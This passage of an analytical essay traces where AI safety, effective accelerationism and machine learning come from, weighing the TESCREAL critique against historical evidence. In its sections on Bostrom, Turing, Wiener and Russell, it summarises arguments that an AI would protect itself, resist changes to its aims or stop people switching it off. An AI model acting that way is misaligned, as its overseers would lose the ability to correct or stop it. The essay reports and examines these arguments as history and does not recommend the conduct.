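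Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute followed in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* collected the arguments the field had developed by then. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that a machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so a very capable system need not have decent aims. Another, instrumental convergence, which builds on work by Steve Omohundro, is that many different goals give a machine the same reasons to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its aims. Bostrom's example is a machine meant to make paperclips that turns the Earth into a factory. Burden thinks the book's publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding.

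The institutional and financial links are also strong. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. According to Truthdig, the cryptocurrency millionaire Vitalik Buterin provided much of the institute's money. The Logic's *Doom Inc* ties the headlines about AI risk to a coordinated, well-funded effort by people and institutions with shared ideas, many of them connected to one another. Effective altruist donors, chiefly Open Philanthropy, have funded a good deal of this work.

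OpenAI and Anthropic both come from the same circle. Religion News Service reports that Altman has said Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. This is unusually good evidence because a founder is naming his own influence, though Yudkowsky now wants such companies to stop. Many of the former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic had ties to Effective Altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". That fairly describes its origins and early funding, but not necessarily the beliefs of people who joined later.

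All this gives a good deal of support to Torres's claim that longtermists pioneered AI safety, but the claim's meaning depends on who counts as a longtermist. Torres told the Truthdig audience that the word "longtermism" dates only from 2017, but that people working to reduce existential risks before then were longtermists. If the word covers anyone who did that work, the claim is nearly true by definition. A more informative claim is that the people who organised the field also valued a vast posthuman future, which is true of Bostrom and of Yudkowsky in 2000.

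The beliefs of a movement's founders are not necessarily shared by everyone they influenced. Vilaça (2026) accuses Torres of the fallacy of composition, treating what is true of some members of a group as true of the whole group, and complains that Torres's picture of transhumanists rests on two texts by Bostrom. The charge concerns Torres's writing on transhumanism and extinction, but the same caution applies to AI safety. A founder's beliefs are evidence about why an institute exists, but only weak evidence about what a statistician who joined it last year believes.

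Without the TESCREAL bundle, there would probably have been no organised field of AI safety by the time *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, because hardly anyone outside it was willing to fund the research. A field might have formed later, once AI systems had improved enough to worry their developers, and its researchers would perhaps have written less about digital people in distant galaxies.

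### Warnings from outside the bundle

The worry that machines might take control is older than the organised movements. In 1951, the year Huxley first lectured on transhumanism, the mathematician Alan Turing argued in a lecture that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities. He said that at some stage we should have "to expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants destroy their machines because they fear this.

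Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), discussed the subject in the journal *Science* in 1960, after a draughts program had learned to beat its programmer. He warned that if people start a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Much current work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on the values or goals people intend, is an attempt to solve this problem.

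The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design a still better one, and so on. Burden quotes him as saying that the first such machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

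Turing and Good were colleagues, so the three cases are not fully independent. But each man reached the worry by thinking about computers, and Huxley's programme for human evolution played no visible part. The worry seems to have passed from computing into the TESCREAL bundle. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge drew heavily on Good in the 1993 essay that popularised the term "singularity", where he wrote of the possible "physical extinction of the human race". Yudkowsky named his institute after the singularity.

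Good was also an enthusiast, and he opened his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He paired utopia with apocalypse more than twenty years before the Extropy Institute opened. Gebru treats that pairing as the distinguishing feature of the TESCREAL bundle, but it may come simply from thinking about a very powerful machine.

A few remarks by eminent people do not make a field, however, and Burden describes most writing on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) give an account that fits the record well in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They write that the alignment community has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, but that a particular network, motivated by existential risk, now makes up much of it.

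Some of the field's mathematics also came from outside it. Burden notes that when Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to reason about machines that maximise expected value, they were following a trend across AI research towards modelling systems as rational agents. The paperclip machine, for example, is a standard textbook agent with a badly chosen goal and too much power.

Lazar's complaint that the critique ignores other strands in the history of AI is strongest here. Torres answered him in Religion News Service by pointing out that the term is new and increasingly used, and by defending its polemical tone, but these points don't address the missing strands.

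#### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Three prominent researchers who now warn about AI made their names in the mainstream of the field. One of them, Stuart Russell, co-wrote its standard university textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argues that the danger comes from how his own field builds machines. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, but they cannot write down everything they care about. Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell quotes Wiener in support. He also has ties to the TESCREAL bundle, since he discusses Bostrom's arguments and Open Philanthropy gave his centre at Berkeley more than $5 million in 2016. But by then he had been asking in print for two decades what would happen if AI research succeeded, so the grant cannot be why he raised the question.

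According to Silva and Oduro, Hinton told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that he feared machines would far outstrip people and "replace us as the apex intelligence". He thought this more serious than bias and discrimination. In several interviews after leaving Google that year, he gave the technical reason that many copies of a digital model can pool what each has learned almost at once, whereas people have to teach one another slowly.

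Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports his argument that rapid progress combined with too little independent oversight is turning a theoretical risk into a practical one. A person could accept this argument without having any opinion on posthumans.

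Gebru and Torres have two replies. One is Torres (2023), *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, which targets a one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton signed with Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to its subheading, leading figures in AI who talk about extinction are "not really concerned with the fate of actual humans". That description fits Hinton badly, because he says he fears the replacement of "us", though it may fit a longtermist who cares mainly about digital descendants.

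The more serious reply is about Hinton's and Bengio's personal contacts. Gebru pointed out at the Truthdig event that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was Hinton's student, and she has linked Bengio's change of mind to his conversation with Tegmark. She also cited Kyunghyun Cho, an influential researcher who once worked under Bengio and who blames ideologies such as Effective Altruism for the talk of existential risk. Torres recalled that, in their own years as a longtermist, people in the community used to discuss how to get Hinton and Bengio to take superintelligence seriously and found it a great struggle.

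Torres's memory suggests that the argument did reach mainstream researchers partly through the bundle, which makes a link of inherited ideas plausible. It also suggests that those researchers resisted the argument for years. Both men spoke out in the spring of 2023, within months of the release of ChatGPT. If exposure to the ideology were enough, they might have changed their minds a decade earlier. AI systems had changed more than anything else in the meantime. The timing doesn't rule out that steady persuasion finally worked, but it fits their own account at least as well.

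The basic worry about control easily passes the counterfactual test. Turing, Wiener and Good had it before the TESCREAL bundle existed, and Russell could have taken it from Wiener.

### From Huxley to a safety researcher

The most distant connection the critique claims is between British eugenics and the people who test language models today. Historians have studied the early part of this chain enough that each step can be checked.

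The first step, from eugenics to Huxley's transhumanism, is very well supported. Dunér records that Huxley became a fellow of the Eugenics Society in 1925, joined its council in 1931, was vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and later became president. He sketched transhumanism in February 1951 and used the sketch in a lecture that year, earlier than the 1957 date in Globaia's digest. He wanted humanity to take charge of its own evolution, partly by biological means, so transhumanism inherited ideas from eugenics as well as sharing a person with it. But Dunér also traces Huxley's transhumanism to experimental biology, the interwar fashion for planning, and a craving for a purpose in life compatible with Darwin's theory.

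Inherited ideas link Huxley to the futurists of the 1960s and 1970s, and the link is stronger for some than for others. D. S. Halacy's *Cyborg* (1965), a popular book about merging people with machines, took the word "transhuman" from Huxley and credited him. The psychologist Abraham Maslow named Huxley as his source for "trans-humanistic" in a 1967 letter. The futurist FM-2030 (born Fereidoun Esfandiary) thought he had come up with "transhuman" while teaching, but reading lists among his papers include Halacy's book. Robert Ettinger, who founded cryonics (freezing dead bodies in the hope of reviving them), wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972 and later said he could not remember where he had come across the word.

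The next figure in the lineage is Max More, co-founder of the Extropy Institute. More recommended Ettinger's book and reviewed FM-2030's favourably, so he inherited ideas from the futurists. Whether he inherited anything directly from Huxley is disputed. More says that the modern movement coined "transhumanism" independently and that Huxley's use of the word became known only years later. Dunér found a list of new words that More published in his magazine *Extropy* in 1991. It credits "transhuman" to Huxley, who had not coined it, and "transhumanism" to More himself. A later issue drops Huxley's name. More had evidently heard of Huxley as a writer on the subject, though Dunér allows that he may still have coined "transhumanism" independently.

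Historians disagree about how much this matters. Elise Bohan calls the supposed link between Huxley's word and the modern movement an error, but according to Dunér, Bohan bases this on remarks by More and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More, who have an obvious interest in the answer. Alison Bashford sees a clear connection and thinks the only real difference is that modern transhumanists put more emphasis on the individual. Dunér's view is closer to Bashford's. She thinks Huxley helped to shape a vision that others then took up, but that the wider cultural and technological trends would most likely have run the same course if he had never coined the term.

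The Extropians are linked to Yudkowsky and Bostrom by shared people, and those two are linked to the first safety organisations by the founding of institutions. Both links are solid. The link from those organisations to current researchers varies by person. Some inherited ideas: they learned their subject on LessWrong and share much of its outlook. Others are connected only by money, through a grant from an effective altruist foundation. An engineer who came to the problem through Russell's textbook may have no link to the TESCREAL bundle beyond similar concerns.

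Every step therefore holds in some form, for at least some people. But the whole chain is much weaker than its individual steps, because no single thing is passed down through all of them. A grant from Dustin Moskovitz, for example, does not carry Huxley's views on heredity. The subject also changed. Huxley wanted to improve human beings, and Dunér reports that he never spoke directly of joining people to machines, although he expressed great interest when someone at a 1963 symposium proposed linking human minds into a "multiple brain". Safety researchers want to stop machines from doing damage, a problem they inherited from the early computer scientists.

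A view of intelligence is the best candidate for an idea that passed all the way from eugenics to AI safety. Silva and Oduro hold that the bundle relies on first-wave eugenicists' conceptions of intelligence and IQ. Bostrom does rank minds on a scale when he defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". But as Burden notes, he means something narrower when he states the orthogonality thesis, roughly skill at prediction and planning. The argument about control needs only the narrower sense. A chess program can outplan its opponent, and recognizing this requires no theory of heredity or ranking of human groups. To show that eugenics survives in safety research itself, a critic would have to find arguments there that fail without the older notion of IQ.

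## The ancestry of accelerationism

Accelerationists and AI safety researchers share some intellectual ancestors, above all the Extropians. Accelerationists also have separate ones, including the far-right British philosopher Nick Land, many free-market economists, and the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who allied himself with Mussolini. Gebru and Torres's critique deals mainly with the shared ancestors.

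Torres gives the fullest account in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (Truthdig, December 2023). OpenAI's board had just dismissed Altman, who was back within a week, and the press was describing the affair as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Torres asks readers to picture a five-foot-square map of ideologies, with Effective Altruism and accelerationism about an inch apart and AI ethics some three feet from both.

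Torres does describe real differences between longtermists and accelerationists. They disagree about the odds of catastrophe, which Verdon puts at "zero or near zero". Longtermists want governments to regulate or halt AGI research. Most accelerationists are libertarians who would rather release advanced systems openly, so that a thousand good AGIs could restrain a dangerous one. Torres compares this to the National Rifle Association's line about good guys with guns. Longtermists also want to maximise value, such as happiness, while Verdon wants to maximise civilisation's energy use.

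The joint paper in *First Monday* appears to cover the subject much more briefly. Globaia's digest of the paper profiles each of the seven ideologies, listing founders, organisations and a lineage, but has no profile of effective accelerationism. It mentions the movement in a timeline entry for 2023, as a "new variant", alongside the pause letter and the founding of xAI. DAIR's page about the paper refers readers to Torres's article for an explanation of effective accelerationism.

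Gebru and Torres both criticize accelerationists harshly. When Verdon announced the movement in May 2022, Gebru called its adherents "absolutely bonkers" and complained of their "god complex", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Torres considers the two camps equally dangerous, each in its own way. But the critics do not trace both camps' ancestry equally far back.

### Nick Land and the older accelerationism

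The idea that people should speed capitalism up rather than resist it goes back at least to 1972, when the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari suggested that the revolutionary course might be to "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. Nick Land, a philosophy lecturer at the University of Warwick, made the idea central to his work in the 1990s. He and Sadie Plant were the leading members of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a small group of theorists and students that also included the critic Mark Fisher. Land wrote about capitalism as though it were an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human society. He did not expect people to survive the result, writing in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

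The group also coined "hyperstition" for an idea that helps to make itself true. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes Land's later example of confidence strengthening an economy. Predictions that AGI is inevitable can work the same way if they persuade investors to fund it.

The theorist Benjamin Noys, not Land, coined the name "accelerationism" around 2010, as a critic of the tendency. According to the conservative outlet Blaze Media, the name was meant to associate the new philosophy with protofascist movements such as Italian Futurism, but many readers found it exciting. So accelerationism, like TESCREAL, got its name from an opponent who was making a point about which movements it was related to. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) defines it as a cultural movement that embraces technology in order to reach a postcapitalist future, and finds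 very few accelerationists left. Verdon and Andreessen would not count as accelerationists under this definition, because they admire capitalism and want more of it.

Land himself moved to the right. From 2007 the programmer Curtis Yarvin, blogging as Mencius Moldbug, argued that liberal democracy had become an oligarchy of bureaucrats and that something closer to monarchy should replace it. Land developed these ideas in a 2012 series of essays, *The Dark Enlightenment*, and the movement became known as neoreaction. The series closes with a biologist's proposal that small groups should redesign their descendants genetically and leave the rest of the species behind. Two years later Land published the essay "Hyper-Racism". These writings give accelerationism a link to eugenics that does not depend on Julian Huxley.

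It is less clear how much of this reached effective accelerationism, though Land's vocabulary certainly did. An early website for the movement contained a promise "to preserve the light of technocapital" and a declaration of "no affinity for biological humans", Religion News Service reports. The word "technocapital" and the indifference to people recall Land. He has since expressed support for the movement, but that is not evidence that he influenced it. Verdon also says he wants to spread consciousness through the universe, a much more optimistic aim than anything in Land's writing.

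The New Atlantis gives a different history, in which readers of Land and Moldbug belong to a separate faction. After Donald Trump's election in 2016 and the public backlash against technology companies, people in the industry looked for new convictions. Some read the neoreactionaries and backed right-wing candidates. Others took up "progress studies", which investigates why economies and sciences advance. Effective accelerationism came later, as a protest against technologists who had become nervous about their own inventions. In an informal Twitter poll, its supporters split about evenly between left and right.

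On this history, AI safety was a cause of effective accelerationism because Verdon and his friends were reacting against it. Torres treats the name they adapted from Effective Altruism as a sign of kinship, but the name is a parody, and people usually parody their opponents. Without Land, much the same movement would probably have appeared under another name, but its founders would have had far less to protest about if AI safety had not existed.

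The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used "accelerationism" in his manifesto to mean hastening social collapse. Verdon's use of the same word is not evidence of where he got his ideas.

### Andreessen's patron saints

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, ends with his own list of more than fifty "patron saints", whose work he recommends in place of citations. The list includes Verdon's pseudonym, Land, Nietzsche and Kurzweil, as well as the economists Adam Smith, David Ricardo, Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Milton Friedman. It also includes Neven Sesardić, a philosopher who has defended research on the heritability of intelligence, and John Galt, the fictional hero of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. But Andreessen also lists Andy Warhol and Bertrand Russell, a socialist who went to prison for his pacifism. Being on the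 list is therefore weaker evidence of influence than being someone Andreessen draws on in the text itself.

Andreessen credits Land by name with the idea of a "techno-capital machine", in which technology and markets together produce endless growth. The idea is clearly inherited, but Land expected the machine to dispose of humanity, whereas Andreessen calls it pro-human.

The Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti receives similar treatment. His 1909 manifesto praised speed and machines, glorified war as the world's only hygiene, and called for poetry to be a violent attack on unknown forces. Andreessen paraphrases the passage on poetry, replacing poetry with technology, and attributes it only to "a manifesto of a different time and place". In 1919, Marinetti co-wrote the founding programme of Italian Fascism. Andreessen had plainly read Marinetti and liked his tone, but the borrowing doesn't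 show that he accepts Marinetti's later politics, any more than Bostrom's transhumanism shows that he accepts Huxley's politics.

Andreessen also has a financial link to neoreaction, since his venture capital firm invested in the software company that Yarvin co-founded. Venture capitalists fund products they expect to sell, so the investment establishes little more than an acquaintance.

The economists matter most to Andreessen's case. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the movement's main claims: all good things come from growth, free markets are the best way to organise a technological society, human wants are infinite, and people should put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop that drives both to infinity. Most of these claims come from economics. Hayek argued that knowledge of what people need and what things cost is scattered among millions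 of individuals, and that prices bring together this knowledge, which no central planner could collect. Andreessen concludes that governments should leave AI to the market.

That conclusion goes further than Hayek's argument. A price reflects what buyers and sellers know about their own costs, but leaves out harm to people who take no part in the sale. Hayek accepted this, and wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that a government could ban certain poisons, or require precautions in their use, without damaging competition. An accelerationist can still argue that AI does not cause this kind of harm, but needs evidence about AI to support the claim.

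Bostrom's argument for state action starts from the same gap. Torres explains in Tech Won't Save Us' *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley* that Bostrom calls protection from existential risk a global public good that also benefits later generations. People who pay nothing for it are protected anyway, and people who do not yet exist cannot pay, so markets will supply too little of it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* objects that accelerationists would run twenty-first-century technology on an eighteenth-century economic system. Bostrom's objection is stronger, because a system's age is a poor reason to reject it.

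### Verdon's argument from physics

Verdon, who once worked on quantum computing at Google, starts from thermodynamics. His argument, as Torres reconstructs it, runs as follows:

1. By the second law of thermodynamics, the universe moves towards maximum entropy, or disorder.
2. Life arose because living things help this along, by taking in usable energy and giving off energy that nothing can use.
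3. Intelligence evolved because more intelligent creatures do this better.
4. Companies, and capitalism itself, are superhuman intelligences that do it better still.
5. A civilisation spread across galaxies would be the most effective of all.
6. Growth of this kind is therefore the "will of the universe".
7. People ought to follow that will by increasing the energy they use, and since AGI is probably the best means, they should build it as fast as possible.

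The opening step is textbook physics, although the second law sets no speed at which entropy must rise. For the origin of life Verdon relies on Jeremy England, a theoretical physicist at MIT. In a 2013 paper on self-replication, England derived a minimum cost for anything that copies itself:

q/T + Δs ≥ k ln(g/δ)

Here q is the heat released by one act of copying, T is the temperature of the surroundings, Δs is the entropy change of the replicator's own material, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The copying rate is g, and δ is the rate at which copies fall back into their raw materials. If g is a million times δ, the logarithm is about 14, so each copy must generate at least about 14k of entropy. Replicators that copy themselves quickly and last a long time must therefore release more heat, other things being equal.

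The inequality sets a minimum for the heat released, but it does not show that releasing heat causes life. A bonfire releases a great deal of heat and leaves no lasting structure. England has also made the bolder conjecture that when an outside source drives energy through matter, the matter will often settle into arrangements that absorbed and dissipated a lot of energy as they formed. This would support Verdon's argument better. Torres calls the theory highly speculative in the Truthdig article and told Tech Won't Save Us that it is scientifically interesting, but objects that Verdon writes as though physicists had established it.

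It is Verdon, not England, who extends the idea to economics. Even the step about intelligence is doubtful, because natural selection favours creatures that leave descendants, however much energy they use, and sloths have survived for millions of years using very little.

Even if every claim up to the fifth step is true, those claims only describe what happens, while the seventh step is about what people ought to do. Only the phrase "will of the universe" connects them. The universe has no will in the ordinary sense, so the phrase either restates the physics or adds a value that doesn't come from physics. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone, and Torres says that any philosophy undergraduate would spot the mistake. The reasoning also implies that people should burn down every forest on Earth, since that would raise entropy quickly,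 but no accelerationist proposes this.

The movement's definitions also contain an unstated value judgment. Verdon and a colleague describe the "technocapital singularity" as the limit of extracting free energy and "converting it to utility at grander and grander scales". Free energy, the energy available to do work, is a physical quantity, but utility is not, and someone has to decide whose utility counts. They add a similar judgment by measuring progress on the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the scale in 1964 to estimate how powerful a radio signal an alien civilisation could send. A type 1 civilisation uses all the energy of its planet, type 2 that of its star and type 3 that of its galaxy. Kardashev classified civilisations by the power they use and did not claim that those using more were better.

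One way Verdon can repair the argument is to state a value openly. He sometimes does this, as when he and his colleague write that the loss of consciousness from the universe would be the worst outcome of all. But then consciousness is what matters morally, and energy is only a means to it. Machines that felt nothing could use as much energy as a galaxy of happy people, so an accelerationist who cares about consciousness has a reason to be careful about which machines take over.

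The other repair is to treat the argument as advice about survival. Societies that stop growing lose out to those that keep growing, so anyone who wants their own society to last should want it to grow. Verdon's remark that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth" fits this reading, which does not confuse facts with values. But if the winners are machines that replace people, this advice gives people no reason to speed their arrival.

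Some accelerationists also say that nobody can stop the process. Obsolete's *human level ai is not inevitable* quotes their manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapital "cannot be stopped", and answers that people choose which technologies to build and have held some back before. The claim also gives accelerationists little reason to campaign against regulation, since it implies that regulation cannot slow AI down.

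### The debt to the Extropians

Torres's case is strongest on Extropianism. Verdon named his AI company Extropic. Torres notes that *Atlas Shrugged*, a novel they share with Andreessen, was on the Extropians' official reading list. The Extropians also opposed the precautionary principle, which holds that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe. They replaced it with a "proactionary principle", under which anyone deciding whether to develop a technology must also count the harm of going without it. Andreessen makes the same point more forcefully when he calls deaths that an AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

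The Extropians' aim and Verdon's are physically compatible, although the Extropians named themselves after the opposite of entropy and Verdon wants more entropy. A growing civilisation can become more organised while the disorder around it increases, just as a refrigerator makes its contents more orderly by heating the kitchen.

Verdon acknowledges other parts of the bundle. He says effective accelerationism "adds pinches of cosmism", and he favours funding the "transhumanist path forward" of joining people to machines. He and a colleague distinguish their view from transhumanism by saying they have no loyalty to biological life. Torres replies that most transhumanists have none either.

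### How far back Torres goes

| Ancestor | Evidence of a link | Treatment in Torres's article |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism and longtermism | A parodied name and some shared goals | Most of the article |
| Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism and transhumanism | Verdon's own words and the name of his company | Several paragraphs, which make the movement an extension of them |
| Jeremy England | Verdon cites his work | About two paragraphs |
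| Nick Land | Andreessen credits him with an idea | One sentence, which calls him a far-right racist |
| The Warwick group and neoreaction | Land's writings; Andreessen's investment in Yarvin's company | None |
| Marinetti | Andreessen adapts his words | None |
| Free-market economists | Andreessen argues from them | None by name, though Torres discusses libertarianism |

Torres and Gebru trace the TESCREAL bundle back to Galton, giving names, dates and offices held. Torres traces accelerationism back only as far as the bundle, so any link to eugenics has to run through Huxley and the Extropians, although Land offers a shorter and uglier one. This account includes the ancestors that accelerationists share with AI safety but omits most of those that set the two apart, which makes them look more closely related than a fuller history would.

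Some reasons for the difference have nothing to do with favouritism. Torres was writing for a general magazine about a dispute in the news. Effective accelerationism also began in 2022, after DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, so it cannot explain why anyone founded them. The scrutiny is less clearly selective if these reasons account for the difference.

Torres's later work does not seem to have filled the gap. The summary of their encyclopedia entry on TESCREAL does not mention accelerationism. Torres has also turned to the prospect that AI will replace humanity, a subject that could lead back to Land, but the argument in Religion News Service is about transhumanists such as Yudkowsky, whom Torres regards as favouring human extinction. This classifies people by the future Torres thinks they want and does not address who influenced whom.

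### Is it a family dispute?

Torres has good evidence that the camps share long-term hopes. MacAskill writes that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. He also worries, like Verdon, that technological progress will stall. Ord extends the Kardashev scale to a fourth type, which would control the energy of the whole accessible universe, about 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> watts. That is more than 10<sup>33</sup> times the roughly 12 trillion watts humanity uses now.

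Some safety advocates say much the same about themselves. When someone on Twitter asked for a word for supporting acceleration in everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's institute, answered "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after Altman's dismissal, called himself a doomer who is "basically e/acc" on everything except attempts to build human-level AI.

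But the exception is AGI, the subject of the whole critique. Accelerationists want companies to build AGI without restrictions, while safety advocates want governments to regulate, pause or ban the work. Torres told Tech Won't Save Us that the main disagreement is about the role of government. Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on "rogue" data centres if nothing else will stop them, according to Globaia. Torres also supports a moratorium, so if the map showed what people want legislators to do about AGI in the next few years, Torres would be much nearer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Verdon.

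Accelerationists draw the line in much the same way. Andreessen's manifesto lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for what it describes as a long campaign against technology. Accelerationists are less opposed to safety research. According to The New Atlantis, Verdon and his pseudonymous co-founder Bayeslord have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord describes as valuable "reliability engineering". They object to basing the pace of development on fear.

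Brennan doubts that even the visions match. They told Religion News Service that it feels dishonest to group Andreessen with their own community. In Brennan's view, Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to rebuild the asteroid belt as a home for immortals.

This fits some of what Andreessen says, but his manifesto is less modest. *Beginning the intelligence age*, by the religious studies scholar Suzanne van Geuns in The Immanent Frame, quotes his claim that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff". He also looks forward to tens of billions of people and the settlement of other planets. He says he is not a utopian, but Torres has some reason not to believe him. Verdon, who talks about galaxies, is a better example of the shared vision. Brennan concedes a resemblance, remarking that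 Lutherans most hate other kinds of Lutherans.

Torres's closest answer in the same report is that the camps differ over timing. Many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence, while accelerationists think it is, and both ultimately want a civilisation spread over many galaxies. This explanation fits people who would build AGI as soon as they thought it safe, such as Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI over safety and then built frontier models themselves. It doesn't fit people who want a ban with no end date. Timing also matters a great deal to a worker whose job depends on whether companies build AGI this decade, even if both camps have the same long-term goal.

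The disagreement rests on what counts as human survival. Torres believes that even the best outcome of the race would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". On that view, a careful route to a posthuman future does look only slightly different from a reckless one. Brennan calls Yudkowsky one of the most profoundly anti-death people they have ever met, and thinks an uploaded mind with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences could still be Brennan. If that is right, the future Yudkowsky hopes for keeps people alive, unlike Land's. If an upload is only a copy, both futures could end with everyone dead, and Torres's grouping of the two is more accurate than their policies suggest.

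## The ancestry of machine learning and the commercial AI industry

Most people who build AI systems are neither accelerationists nor safety advocates. They work on models that perform well and that customers will pay for, and outsiders often treat them as the mainstream, with no ideology worth tracing. But this mainstream includes both a science and a commercial position, which have separate histories. Machine learning is the study of programs that get better at a task by finding patterns in data. The commercial position is that AI is a product like any other, and that companies should build and sell it with light regulation. A university researcher can practise the science and reject the commercial view, which an investor can hold without understanding the science.

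Eugenicists developed some of the mathematics that machine learning relies on. They had much less influence on the commercial AI industry's outlook, which comes more from defence contracts, the American counterculture and free-market politics.

### Galton, Pearson and Spearman

Galton developed his statistics through his work on heredity. In 1886 he published the heights of 928 adult children and their 205 pairs of parents. Where the parents' heights averaged three inches above the mean, the children were only about two inches above it. Galton called this "regression towards mediocrity", and it seemed to limit what selective breeding could achieve.

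Regression appears whenever two quantities vary together imperfectly, so it is not a force of heredity. Students who come top in one exam do less well, on average, in the next. It also works backwards in time, since very tall children have parents who are, on average, less unusually tall. By 1888 Galton had realised that he could measure how closely any two quantities vary together, and he called the measure correlation.

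Karl Pearson, Galton's disciple at University College London, published the modern formula for correlation in 1896. In a 1903 lecture he used it to argue that people inherit their minds as they inherit their bodies. Teachers had rated schoolchildren for ability and temperament, and siblings' ratings correlated at around 0.5, about as strongly as their heights. But siblings also share a home, and a correlation cannot separate the effects of home and ancestry. Although Pearson's inference was bad, the formula was sound, and epidemiologists later used the same kind of arithmetic to link smoking to lung cancer.

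Pearson became the university's first Galton Professor of Eugenics in 1911 and founded the journal *Annals of Eugenics* in 1925. In its first volume, he and Margaret Moul published a study of Jewish immigrant children in London, whom they judged inferior on average to native children. An essay on the blog Ongoing Class Struggle (2022) argues that this racialism was more than prejudice, because Galton's idea of a race was statistical. He defined a race as an ideal form from which individuals deviate in all directions, and he applied the idea to judges, poets and military commanders as well as to peoples.

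In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and explained this by a single underlying ability, general intelligence, which he called *g*. In 1912 he and the psychiatrist Bernard Hart imagined requiring a minimum score to vote or have children. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern of correlations would appear if each test drew on a different sample of many small, independent abilities, so Spearman's data could not show that *g* was a single ability.

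Torres connects this history to the TESCREAL bundle. In ZNetwork's *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, they told the journalist Doug Henwood that leading eugenicists developed IQ tests to confirm the racial ranking they already believed in. That describes some American testers fairly well. But Alfred Binet, who published the first practical intelligence test in Paris in 1905, wanted to find children who needed extra help at school and thought teaching could raise their scores. Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman then adapted his test in the United States and used it to support eugenics.

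The first version of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper about GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers, took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 editorial. Signed by 52 academics in response to the furore over *The Bell Curve*, the editorial also asserted that racial groups differ in average IQ. The researchers removed the reference after critics pointed this out. This is a clear case of inherited ideas, since the paper cited its source. The paper also lost very little when the reference was removed, because its claims about GPT-4 rested on the tasks the model could do.

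### Fisher's irises

Ronald Fisher succeeded Pearson as Galton Professor in 1933 and took over the *Annals of Eugenics*. He campaigned for voluntary sterilisation and worried that the upper classes were having too few children. In 1936 he published "The Use of Multiple Measurements in Taxonomic Problems" in the journal. Generations of machine-learning students have used the paper's iris dataset in their first weeks, usually without knowing where it was published.

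Fisher wanted to tell species of iris apart by measurement. The botanist Edgar Anderson had measured the length and width of the petals and sepals (the outer parts that enclose the bud) on 50 flowers from each of three species. Each measurement separates some of the flowers on its own. Petal length separates *Iris setosa* from *Iris versicolor* well, since their averages differ by 2.8 cm and flowers of the same species typically vary by only about 0.35 cm. Fisher looked for a weighted sum of all four measurements that would separate the species even better.

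A good score should put the two species far apart and keep flowers of the same species close together. Fisher therefore chose the weights that make this ratio as large as possible:

(difference between the two species' average scores)² ÷ (variance of the scores within a species)

The solution is w = S<sup>−1</sup>(m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>2</sub>), where w is the list of weights and m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the two species' average measurements. S describes how much each measurement varies within a species and how far the measurements rise and fall together. Dividing by S, in effect, gives less weight to noisy measurements and avoids double-counting the information shared by related measurements such as petal length and petal width.

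| Measurement (cm) | Average, *setosa* | Average, *versicolor* | Fisher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 5.01 | 5.94 | 1 |
| Sepal width | 3.43 | 2.77 | 5.90 |
| Petal length | 1.46 | 4.26 | −7.13 |
| Petal width | 0.25 | 1.33 | −10.10 |
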